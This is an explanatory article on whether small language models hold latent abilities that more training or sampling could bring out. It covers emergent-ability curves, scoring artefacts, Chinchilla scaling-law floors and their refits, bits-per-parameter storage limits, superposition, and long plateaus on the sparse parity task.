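# Do small models have latent capabilities that appear only with more training or inference compute?

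## The hypothesis and the terms needed to test it

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Some have a few million adjustable numbers and others have hundreds of billions, and the larger ones can do tasks that the smaller ones fail, such as adding long numbers or answering exam questions in law and history. Researchers call such abilities emergent. Small models may be unable to acquire them at all, or researchers may have stopped too early to notice that small models can acquire them with longer training or more computation when answering. People who lean towards the second view speak of "latent capabilities", a loose term that has to be broken into more specific claims before anyone can test it.

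### How a training run works

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay fixed when the model answers a question. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how poorly the model predicted the token that actually came next. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so it is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 0.11 for 0.9 and zero for certainty. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, before any specialised tuning, and the pretraining loss is the average loss over a large body of general text.

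Each training step computes the loss on a batch of text and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens in about 50,000 steps, or roughly four million tokens per step. Researchers measure training compute in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations, and commonly estimate six per parameter per token. Training a model on ten times as many tokens therefore takes about as much compute as training a model ten times larger on the original number. Compute-optimal training divides a fixed compute budget between model size and tokens to get the lowest loss. Overtraining means using more tokens than is compute-optimal for a given model size. It is different from overfitting, which means memorising the training examples at the expense of performance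 on new ones.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in a training run. The Pythia models, a public family of language models, come with 154 checkpoints per run, from the random starting weights to step 143,000. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes. The ten runs differ in their random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Training the same model with different seeds produces different networks, which do not always end up with the same abilities.

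### The curves of 2022

The modern debate starts with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defines an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". The paper collects published results and plots task scores against training compute in FLOPs and, separately, against parameter count. Each point is a separate, finished model. On the tasks it selects, scores stay near random guessing over a wide range of scales and then rise well above it. On one arithmetic benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion.

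*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) quotes accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Most of the gain comes between the last two sizes, which differ more than thirteenfold. The paper also objects to the word "emergence". In physics, the word means that a system reorganises so that a shorter description is enough to predict it, whereas in the literature on language models it usually means that a score jumped unexpectedly. The second sense is the relevant one here, with performance near chance in smaller models and well above chance in larger ones.

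Wei and colleagues point out that many model families use the same number of training examples at every size. A plot of such a family contains no small model that trained for much longer than the others, so it cannot show whether a small model lacks an ability because it is too small or because it had too little training for its size.

Wei and colleagues did not set out to show that an ability requires a specific scale, and they expected better data, architectures and training procedures to bring some abilities to smaller models. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, LaMDA at 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 at 175 billion scored near random, while Google's PaLM scored above random at 62 billion. This is good evidence that size alone does not determine when an ability appears. It is not evidence that longer training helps, because the smaller PaLM also used less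 training compute. Wei and colleagues suggested its data and architecture as likely reasons for its better scores, but nobody had isolated the cause. In their list of future directions, they stated the hypothesis without testing it, writing that larger datasets would let models train for longer, which could allow more emergent abilities at a fixed model size.

### The metric objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from how the tests are scored. Suppose a model's chance of getting a single token right rises smoothly with size. If the test gives credit only when every token of the answer is right, the score is roughly that chance raised to the power of the answer's length in tokens, so a smooth rise in per-token accuracy produces a steep rise in the score.

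If a task has ten steps that must all be correct, and errors at different steps are independent, a model with per-step accuracy *p* completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰. The middle column gives the loss on a step if *p* is also the probability that the model assigns to the correct step.

| Accuracy per step | Loss per step | Accuracy on all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
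| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

From the top row to the bottom, per-step accuracy improves by less than a quarter, while the score on the whole task grows more than eightfold. A weaker model, with a per-step accuracy of 0.50, completes about one task in a thousand, so it will most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions. Anyone who saw only that score would conclude that the model lacks the skill, even though it gets half of the steps right.

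Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they replaced exact-match accuracy with token edit distance, which counts the token changes needed to correct an answer, the jump became a gradual improvement. They also tried keeping exact match and enlarging the test set, and found that even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and an all-or-nothing multiple-choice score.

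Schaeffer told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more careful, and its limitations section warns against reading it as a claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. That caution is warranted, because the choice of metric is itself open to dispute. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) points out that edit distance is a doubtful measure of arithmetic, since a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports Jason Wei's reply that in arithmetic only the right answer matters.

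Jumps on multiple-choice questions are harder to explain, because each question has only one step and errors cannot compound. An all-or-nothing score can still produce a jump there, which a continuous measure should remove. One such measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and the correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues found that LaMDA's jumps vanished under it. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) applied the same score to other models and to two large exam-style benchmarks, and the jumps remained. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports two multiple-choice tasks with a jump under both all-or-nothing and continuous metrics. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) concludes that well-chosen metrics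 remove only some of the irregularity.

A Korean benchmark shows both the appeal and the limits of the compounding explanation. In *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, Son, Ko and Choi (2025) wrote a program that generates questions about Korean holidays, calendars, ages and zodiac signs, with solutions of up to seven steps, and tested 20 models on them. Models trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, by their estimate, solved almost nothing, and scores rose steeply above that threshold. They then looked at accuracy step by step, fitting a straight line to the weaker models and using it to predict the accuracy of the top five. The line predicted accuracy well at every intermediate step but failed at the final one.

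That final step in the zodiac questions is a simple division, which should not require a giant model, so Son and colleagues attribute the failure to errors that accumulate along the way. They may be right, but they did not split the tasks into finer steps to check. If errors accumulated steadily, one would also expect the fit to worsen gradually, but theirs holds until the last step and then breaks. More relevant to small models, they also found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters beat LG's EXAONE 3.5 with 32 billion, which they attribute to Qwen2.5 having three times as many training tokens. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models come from different companies and were trained on different data.

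### Sudden across sizes, sudden within a run

Scores can jump suddenly between models of different sizes or during the training of a single model, and the two are easy to confuse. Wei and colleagues plotted the scores of finished models of different sizes. Baherwani and colleagues saw a jump during training when they gave Pythia models a text with a repeated pattern to complete. The probability of the right token stayed very small for much of a run, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so the objection about all-or-nothing scoring does not explain this jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures during training.

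A sudden gain in ability during training can produce a jump in scores across model sizes. Suppose three models in a family all stop training at step 100,000. The large one learns addition at step 40,000, the medium one at 90,000, and the small one would learn it at 250,000. A plot of score against size shows a jump between small and medium, which a reader might take for a limit on small models. The plot would look the same if the small model would never learn addition. We can distinguish the two cases only by training the small model for longer, so the quantity to measure is the convergence time, the number of steps or tokens until an ability reaches a stated threshold.

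The Pythia runs fit this picture but can't show which of its two versions is correct. Larger models learned the repetition skill earlier on average, and some runs of smaller models still lacked it at step 143,000, the last step recorded.

Jumps within a run also come in two forms. In abrupt learning, the training loss plateaus and then drops, so for a long time the model appears to make no progress even on its training data. In grokking, the model fits its training examples early, but its accuracy on unseen examples rises only much later. A researcher who sees only the training loss will notice abrupt learning but miss grokking. The model may still be learning during either plateau. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a puzzle in which a few bits out of many determine the answer, and showed that training steadily strengthens the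 correct solution while loss and error stay flat. This result is encouraging for anyone who suspects hidden ability in small models, but a network halfway to a solution still cannot perform the task.

### Three meanings of "latent"

An ability is representable in a model if some setting of its weights would perform the task, whether or not training ever finds that setting. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhilin Zhao (2026) separates approximation theory, the study of which functions a network can represent efficiently, from optimisation theory, the study of whether training reaches useful ones. Representability is a weak property because a model may be able to represent many tasks that it will never perform.

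An ability is learnable with more training if the model cannot do the task yet but would learn it from more of the same training. For example, a learner driver who stalls on hills after ten lessons may manage them after forty lessons of the same kind. If the driver needs a different instructor or a special course on hills, the ability does not meet this definition, because more of the original lessons would not have been enough.

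An ability is present but unexpressed if the model's trained weights already support the task but ordinary prompting does not bring it out, much as some people can type their bank PIN but cannot recite it. Elicitation is the general name for methods of bringing out such abilities, such as better prompts, repeated sampling, and light fine-tuning (a short extra round of training).

Both of the stronger properties imply representability, but it doesn't imply either of them. They also call for different experiments, since one requires more training and the other requires leaving the weights unchanged or nearly unchanged. The two can be hard to separate. Baherwani and colleagues took a checkpoint from just before a skill appeared and transplanted attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, into it from the next checkpoint. With 16 transplanted patterns, the earlier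 checkpoint recovered most of the later one's performance. This suggests that the earlier weights already contained much of what the task needs, but the transplanted patterns came from a network that had trained for longer, and no prompt could have supplied them.

### Four positions and a tenfold longer run

The hypothesis predicts that a small model scoring near chance on some task will gain the ability if it is trained much longer on the same kind of data, for example ten times longer. Huang and colleagues, who do not hold this view in general, fairly describe it as the possibility that the small model is "just undertrained" and will eventually catch up with a larger model that learns faster from the same data. Du and colleagues come closest to proposing a mechanism. In their account, an ability appears once pretraining loss falls below a certain value, and models of different sizes with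 the same loss perform about equally well. If so, a small model needs only enough training tokens to reach that loss.

As it stands, the prediction is too hard to falsify, because if training ten times longer fails, a defender can ask for a hundred times. The hypothesis is testable only if a convergence time is fixed in advance, perhaps by extrapolating from slightly larger models. The other half of the hypothesis, about inference compute, is that the ability is present but unexpressed. It predicts that correct answers will turn up among many sampled ones before any further training.

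Those who believe in a ceiling expect the tenfold run to flatten out with the ability still missing. Huang and colleagues argue that a smaller model cannot learn some of what a larger one learns, even with infinite data. They start from a standard formula in which loss has one part that shrinks with more data and another that shrinks only with more parameters. With the exponents they quote, ten times more data cuts the data part to a little under a third and leaves the size part unchanged. In a small artificial experiment, they trained networks for 100,000 steps and found no further improvement in runs up to ten times longer. They grant that the small network could represent each task by itself, and attribute the failure to competition from more common tasks in the data, so theirs is a ceiling on learning. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024)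 describes a stricter ceiling. A transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve the paper's retrieval task with fewer than a certain number of layers, however long it is trained.

The formula also shows that the hypothesis can hold for some tasks and the ceiling for others. Suppose Du and colleagues are right that a model must reach a certain loss to gain an ability. Longer training will get it there if that loss is above the floor set by the model's size, but never if it is below.

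*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes chance. It argues that a given model either has an ability or lacks it, and that the probability of having it changes smoothly with size. A plot with one run per size can therefore show a sudden jump just because one seed was unlucky and the next was lucky. The paper accepts that there is a minimum size, but places it well below the size at which most runs succeed. The implications for training ten times longer are less clear, because the paper deals with size and data more than duration. If an unlucky network is stuck, more steps will not help, though a new seed might. If the network could still succeed through a random event during training, more steps raise its odds. In both cases, one long run is weak evidence, and the share of many runs that succeed is more informative.

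If the measurement view is right, the tenfold run should bring small, steady gains in loss and partial credit, while a strict score may stay at zero or jump. The point at which it jumps should depend on the length of the answer, as in the ten-step example. This view conflicts with the others on the shape of the curve but makes no prediction about whether a small model eventually catches up, so it could be entirely right about the jumps of 2022 whether or not small models have a ceiling.

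If a small model still fails after ten times the training, it may have reached its ceiling, but poorly chosen hyperparameters could also be the cause. These are training settings such as the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights), and small models are more sensitive to them. When Lourie and colleagues drew settings at random, 7.9% of them came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. With only four or sixteen settings per size, the usual smooth relation between size and loss was not visible, and estimating it accurately took 256.

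## The limits of a small model trained without end

Whether a small model could catch up with a larger one, given unlimited text, depends on how much of its loss more text can remove. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

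L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five letters are fitted constants. Researchers call the formula the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained to test its conclusions.

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^α, the size term, is the extra loss of a perfectly trained model with only N parameters. B/D^β, the data term, is the further loss from stopping after a limited number of steps on a limited sample. Training on more tokens shrinks only the data term, which approaches zero. A model trained forever on fresh text would therefore approach a floor of E + A/N^α.

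In theory, the size term describes the best possible network of a given size, so it is a limit on what the network can represent. But the constants come from losses reached in training, so the fitted size term also includes the loss from anything the network could represent but never learns. The floor is therefore a limit on what the network can learn with more training.

The original constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the runs from the coloured dots in a published plot, set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again. They traced the error to rounding and to an optimiser that had stopped too early, and one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed the early stopping. Their values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values, ten times more data cuts the data term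 to 43% of its former value, whereas the exponents quoted by Huang and colleagues would imply a cut to just under a third.

### What more data can recover

Huang and colleagues use the law to divide the gap between a small and a large model into two kinds. They compare the small model's floor with the loss of a large model that had compute-optimal training. If the small model is behind after compute-optimal training but its floor is below the large model's loss, they call the difference "learnable via data scaling". If its floor is above the large model's loss by more than a small margin, matching the large model takes more parameters, and they call the difference "learnable via model scaling".

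This comparison assumes a finite amount of training for the large model and an infinite amount for the small one. If both trained forever, no smaller model would ever match the larger one, because the smaller model's size term is always larger.

Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, makes a good target. Under the refitted law its size term is 0.081 and its data term 0.075, for a total loss of 1.974. A 20-billion-parameter model has a size term of 0.126, so to match Chinchilla it must get its data term down to 0.031. That takes about 16 trillion tokens. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

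| Parameters | Tokens needed | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (Chinchilla = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 100 | 1.3 |
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 810 | 3.3 |
| 15 billion | 76 trillion | 5,100 | 12 |
| 12 billion | 1,300 trillion | 108,000 | 160 |
| 10 billion | no amount is enough | – | – |

The threshold is about 10.7 billion parameters. Halving the model's size takes little extra compute, but the extra compute needed rises sharply as the size approaches the threshold.

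The 20-billion row describes an ordinary training run by recent standards. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), which studies overtrained models that sample many answers, lists Google's Gemma-7B at 6 trillion tokens, or about 860 per parameter. Nobody has done a training run like the one in the 12-billion row.

The law predicts that a small model can match a large one more easily when the large one was undertrained, as most were in 2022. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. A 13-billion-parameter model would match its loss after 5.7 trillion tokens, using 1.4 times the compute, and only models below about 6 billion parameters could never match it. GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition came between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. If ability depends on loss, training the smaller model for longer could have closed that gap. This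 estimate is rough because the law was fitted to other training data, but it favours the hypothesis for some of the best-known jumps.

Large models now train for longer too, which raises the catch-up threshold further. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. If a 70-billion-parameter model were trained on that many tokens, the threshold under the refitted law would be about 27 billion parameters instead of 10.7 billion.

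### An error in the exponents

Huang and colleagues support their second category with a difference between two exponents. They write that loss falls with model size as N^−0.34 under compute-optimal training and as N^−0.46 with endless data. A short derivation shows that the Chinchilla law doesn't allow such a difference.

Training compute is proportional to N × D, so at a fixed budget a model with 1% more parameters gets about 1% fewer tokens. At the compute-optimal point this trade must leave the loss unchanged. The extra parameters reduce the size term by α·A/N^α per unit of relative change, and the missing tokens increase the data term by β·B/D^β. Setting the two equal makes the data term α/β times the size term, so:

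- Compute-optimal training: L = E + (1 + α/β) · A/N^α
- Endless data: L = E + A/N^α

After subtracting E, both curves fall with the same exponent, α, and differ by a constant factor of 1 + α/β, which is 1.95 with the refitted values. A small model can therefore match a compute-optimal larger one only if it has at least (1 + α/β)^(−1/α) times as many parameters, which is 0.146, or about one-seventh, at every scale. Chinchilla was close to compute-optimal, so its threshold of 10.7 billion parameters is near a seventh of its 70 billion.

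The figure of 0.46 probably comes from a mix-up. In Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, 0.46 is the exponent for how the best model size grows with compute, while the exponents for the loss are 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data. Using a single exponent for the loss would wrongly predict that the smallest model able to catch up stays a constant fraction of the large one's size as both grow. With two different exponents, that fraction would shrink.

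Most of the argument still holds, except for the inference from the gap between the exponents. The two definitions don't depend on the exponents, and there is a part of the loss that only larger models can reach whenever the size term is positive and falls with N. The law doesn't show which tasks make up this unreachable part, so Huang and colleagues rely on separate experiments with rare tasks to identify them.

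### How far to trust the floor

No run has ever reached a floor. Chinchilla has over four times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit and was trained on nearly three times as many tokens as the longest run. The model in the 12-billion-parameter row is within the fitted range for size, but it would need about 2,600 times as many tokens as the longest run. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that power laws need not hold in the limit.

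The conclusion that a 10-billion-parameter model can never match Chinchilla's loss also depends on a difference smaller than the error in reading a single run's loss. The model's floor is less than 0.004 above Chinchilla's loss, and Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses off the plot only to within about 0.01. Fitting hundreds of runs together averages out some of that error, but it can't show whether the curve keeps its shape outside the range of the data.

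Even the same training runs can support very different extrapolations. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) searched four sets of real runs, including the Chinchilla reconstruction, for alternative scaling-law constants that fit at least as well as those from the standard procedure. At 300 times the largest training compute, the resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of that spread exists because the standard procedure doesn't find the best fit, but in an artificial example, estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75. These extrapolations all kept to 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the usual advice on how to balance size and data, but training a small model without end moves it ever further from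 that balance.

Unbalanced runs are also where the formula itself does worst. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found errors of several percent when a model was very small for its data or very large for it. The Chinchilla law adds the size and data terms separately, so the benefit of extra data is the same for a small model as for a large one. In their measurements, increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the separate gains would suggest, which means that extra data does less for a small model. They propose a coupled law:

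L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k = 1, the coupled law is the same as the Chinchilla law. On the two main sets of runs, the fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45, and the coupled law predicted held-out runs better than the Chinchilla law did. On the original Chinchilla runs, k was 0.77 and the two laws did about equally well.

The coupled law still has a floor, at (A/N^α)^k + E. Both k and E cancel when one solves for the smallest model that could match a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the published constants are enough to compare the thresholds:

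| Training runs | Law | Smallest model that can catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original fit | additive | 3.9 billion |
| Chinchilla, refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | additive | 10.7 billion |
| Farseer (404 public runs) | additive | about 0.8 billion |
| Farseer | coupled | about 7 billion |
| SK-Grid (134 runs by Videau and colleagues) | additive | about 7 billion |
| SK-Grid | coupled | about 13 billion |

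Rounding in the constants behind the last four rows could shift those thresholds by as much as a factor of two, but it can't explain the gap between the two Farseer rows. The same 404 runs imply either that a model of about a billion parameters could eventually match one of 70 billion, or that only a model several times larger could. Every version has a threshold, but its value is uncertain by about a factor of ten.

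When Videau and colleagues switch to the coupled law on the Farseer runs, E falls from 0.45 to 0.03. They don't conclude that the floor has vanished, because none of their runs is long enough to separate a constant from a term that is still slowly shrinking.

Fresh text is also finite, and a model that has to read the same text repeatedly may start to overfit. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) add to the law a penalty that grows with the number of passes and with model size, and shrinks with the amount of unique text. The penalty is smaller for small models, but it still means that endless passes over a fixed set of text are not equivalent to endless data. Some small models also deteriorate for other reasons. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), the loss of the 14-million-parameter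 Pythia model got worse near the end of training. A model of the same size from another family, OLMo, did not deteriorate under the same conditions, so this doesn't happen to all small models.

### Equal loss and equal ability

Even if a 20-billion-parameter model reached Chinchilla's loss, it might still lack some of Chinchilla's abilities. Lourie and colleagues, however, assume that models with the same loss have the same abilities as long as their pretraining data is the same, and they cite earlier evidence that this holds across model sizes, architectures and even tokenizers.

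But loss is an average over all tokens, and a particular ability may affect very few of them. Suppose two models differ only on one token in a thousand, where one is certain of the right answer and the other gives it a probability of 2%. Their average losses differ by 0.0039, which is about the gap between the 10-billion-parameter model's floor and Chinchilla's loss. A gap of that size could come from the complete lack of one ability or from slightly worse predictions on every token.

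Two models with the same average loss can likewise differ in what they do well. A small model might make up for failures on rare material by doing slightly better on common material, and Huang and colleagues expect small models to favour common tasks. They didn't test heavily overtrained models, so their work doesn't show whether a small model trained for a long time would differ in this way from a large model trained briefly to the same loss.

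Test scores can also level off well before the loss does. *EvoLM* (2025) reports that benchmark gains diminished rapidly after 80 to 160 tokens per parameter in models of 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters trained on up to 320 billion tokens. Yet the refitted Chinchilla law implies that a 1-billion-parameter model would still lower its loss by about 0.085 between 80 and 320 tokens per parameter, which is more than the whole data term for the Chinchilla model itself. A benchmark plateau is therefore weak evidence that a model has reached the lowest loss it can reach.

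### Bits per parameter

Researchers can measure a ceiling more directly by testing how many facts a model can store. A model can't work out an arbitrary birth date from general principles, so it has to store the date in its weights. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of invented people, giving each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. These details carry about 47 bits per person, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. They used how well a trained model predicted the details to calculate the minimum number of bits it had stored.

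Across many sizes and shapes, models stored about 2 bits per parameter when trained on each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when trained on each fact 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can store the facts about roughly four million of these people. These results give some support to both sides of the debate. A model trained on each fact 100 times looks full but can learn about twice as much with longer training. After 1,000 exposures it is close to its limit, and Allen-Zhu and Li think further training may not help.

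Poor data can keep a model far below that ceiling, so a small model that seems full may only be limited by how its training text is organised. When seven out of eight training tokens were useless filler, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much of the useful material as they did without the filler. With 1,000 exposures, the shortfall was only a factor of 1.3. Marking the useful text with a special token, as a web address marks a Wikipedia page, cut the shortfall at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

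Morris and colleagues measured storage with random strings of tokens, which have no patterns to learn. They trained models on ever larger sets of strings until the total amount memorised stopped growing, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits. Their figure is higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per parameter, probably because it counts any compression of an exact string, while Allen-Zhu and Li count facts that appeared in varied wording during training and that the model can use to answer questions.

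More recent measurements vary. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for networks that memorised random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports about 2 bits per parameter for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a finished model. Both papers present their figures as amounts the networks demonstrably stored, not as upper limits. Capacity appears to grow in proportion to parameter count, but no single bits-per-parameter figure fits every kind of network and data.

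Converting bits into real knowledge is harder still. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion parameters would be enough to store all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over the data. The two estimates differ in the collections they cover and the amount of repetition, but a gap this wide shows that such figures are only a rough guide when applied to a real exam.

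Storage limits matter much less for skills than for facts. A procedure for adding numbers takes far less room than a list of answers, and it works on sums the model has never seen. On ordinary text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorise individual passages until their capacity is full. As the dataset grows beyond that point, they memorise less of it and learn more patterns that they can reuse. Smaller models reach that point with less text. A small model should therefore have a much lower ceiling on trivia than on arithmetic, and limited storage may explain its failure on a history exam better than its failure at addition.

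### Missing features or blurred ones

A small model without room for all its material could drop the rare material altogether or keep everything in a degraded form. The size term doesn't show which happens. Liu, Liu and Gore argue for the second possibility in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025).

A model represents its input at each layer as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. Researchers often treat a feature, such as a word or a topic, as a direction in the space of these lists. A model of width *m* has room for only *m* directions at right angles to each other, and language has far more features than that. The model can store extra features along directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then weakly activates others, which adds noise. The average squared overlap between two random directions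 is 1/*m*, so a model half as wide has about twice the interference.

The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes a simplified network with a setting that controls how much its features may overlap. With little overlap, the network kept only the common features, and its error came from the ones it discarded. With strong overlap, it kept all the features, and its error came from interference between them. That error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the network's width, almost regardless of how common each feature was.

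The team then examined the output layers of four families of language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token had a representation, the representations overlapped, and the overlaps shrank with width as predicted. The models' loss fell as a power of width with an exponent of 0.91, and the Chinchilla data gave 0.88, both near the theoretical value of 1. These results are consistent with the Chinchilla law's smaller exponent of 0.34, which applies to parameter count rather than width. Among the models that Hoffmann and colleagues list, width grows from 640 to 3,584 while the parameter count grows from 73 million to 6.8 billion, roughly as width to the power 2.6, so an exponent of 0.34 in parameters is about 0.9 in width.

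If the size term is mostly interference, more training can't remove it, because the crowding comes from the model's width. Whether a feature has been dropped or only blurred matters more for elicitation. Elicitation can't bring out a feature the model has dropped, but a model that holds the feature in blurred form might give the right answer more probability than chance, though not enough to produce it reliably. The ability would then be at least partly present but unexpressed.

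*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the measurements concern the output layer and treat individual tokens as the features, so they don't establish what drives the loss in the rest of the network. A small model may well hold a blurred version of every word in its vocabulary and still have no procedure for long division, even a blurred one. The toy networks of Huang and colleagues do drop some features, keeping only those that reduce the loss most.

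## Long plateaus and sudden learning in small networks

Scaling laws describe an average loss that falls smoothly, but performance on a single task can stay flat for most of a training run and then improve very quickly. Researchers study such plateaus in networks small enough to train thousands of times. They use puzzles whose solutions they already know, so they can look inside a network that still scores at chance and check whether training has begun to build the solution.

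### A puzzle with no partial credit

In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) describe one such puzzle in terms of a light bulb. Suppose the bulb has 50 switches, but only three of them matter. Flipping any of those three always turns the bulb on or off, and flipping the other 47 does nothing. The learner sees random settings of all 50 switches, each with the resulting state of the bulb, and has to work out which three matter. This is the sparse parity task, with n = 50 switches of which k = 3 are relevant. "Parity" means whether the number of relevant switches in the up position is odd or even, which alone determines the bulb's state.

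The task needs very little data. There are 19,600 ways to choose three switches from 50, and each example rules out about half of the wrong choices, so 20 examples are usually enough to identify the right one.

Finding the right switches is the hard part, because a partly correct guess is no more accurate than chance. Suppose that switches 4, 17 and 31 matter and the learner has found 4 and 17. The bulb also depends on switch 31, which is up in half of the examples, so a prediction from 4 and 17 alone is right half the time. Adding a wrong third switch doesn't help, so the learner gets no sign that it is getting closer until it has found all three.

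Barak and colleagues trained 15 network designs on this task, using up to 30 switches, of which two to four were relevant. The designs included ordinary two-layer networks with 10 to 1,000 hidden neurons, single neurons with wave-shaped or zigzag responses, and networks that multiply several weighted sums together. Every step used new examples, so there was no fixed training set to memorise. For every combination of design, batch size, starting distribution and loss function, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of four learning rates. In most designs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly to zero.

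The number of steps grew roughly as n^O(k), or n raised to a power proportional to k, and the growth became steeper for larger n. This rate is close to the theoretical minimum for methods that learn from noisy averages, as gradient training does.

Very small networks also learned the task. A two-layer network of the kind tested needs at least k hidden neurons to represent the solution, and networks with exactly k still learned it as long as each batch had at least 16 examples.

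### How the solution grows while the error stays flat

Two results from Barak and colleagues suggest that a network does not solve this puzzle by drifting at random until it hits the right three switches. If it did, each step would have the same chance of success and very short runs would be the most common, but they ran a million trials and saw no such early successes. Runs with the same initial weights also finished at similar times even when the training examples differed, which is hard to explain if the examples push the network in random directions.

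Their explanation starts from a small bias in the first gradient. If a switch counts as +1 when it is up and –1 when it is down, the bulb's state is the product of the relevant switches. A neuron with equal weights on all switches is active when more switches are up than down. Training changes each of its weights in proportion to the bulb's state times that switch's setting, averaged over the examples in which the neuron is active.

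A relevant switch cancels out of the product, leaving the other k – 1 relevant switches, while an irrelevant switch joins the product, making k + 1. With two relevant switches, for example, the average for one of them is the average setting of the other, and that switch is up more often than not when most switches are up. The average for an irrelevant switch involves a product of three switches, which is much more weakly correlated with the majority.

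For 51 switches with two relevant ones, the average gradient is about 0.056 for a relevant switch and 0.001 for an irrelevant one. A batch of a few thousand examples is enough to tell them apart. With four relevant switches, the signal on a relevant switch is 49 times weaker, so it takes about 2,400 times as many examples to stand out from the noise, which explains the steep dependence on k.

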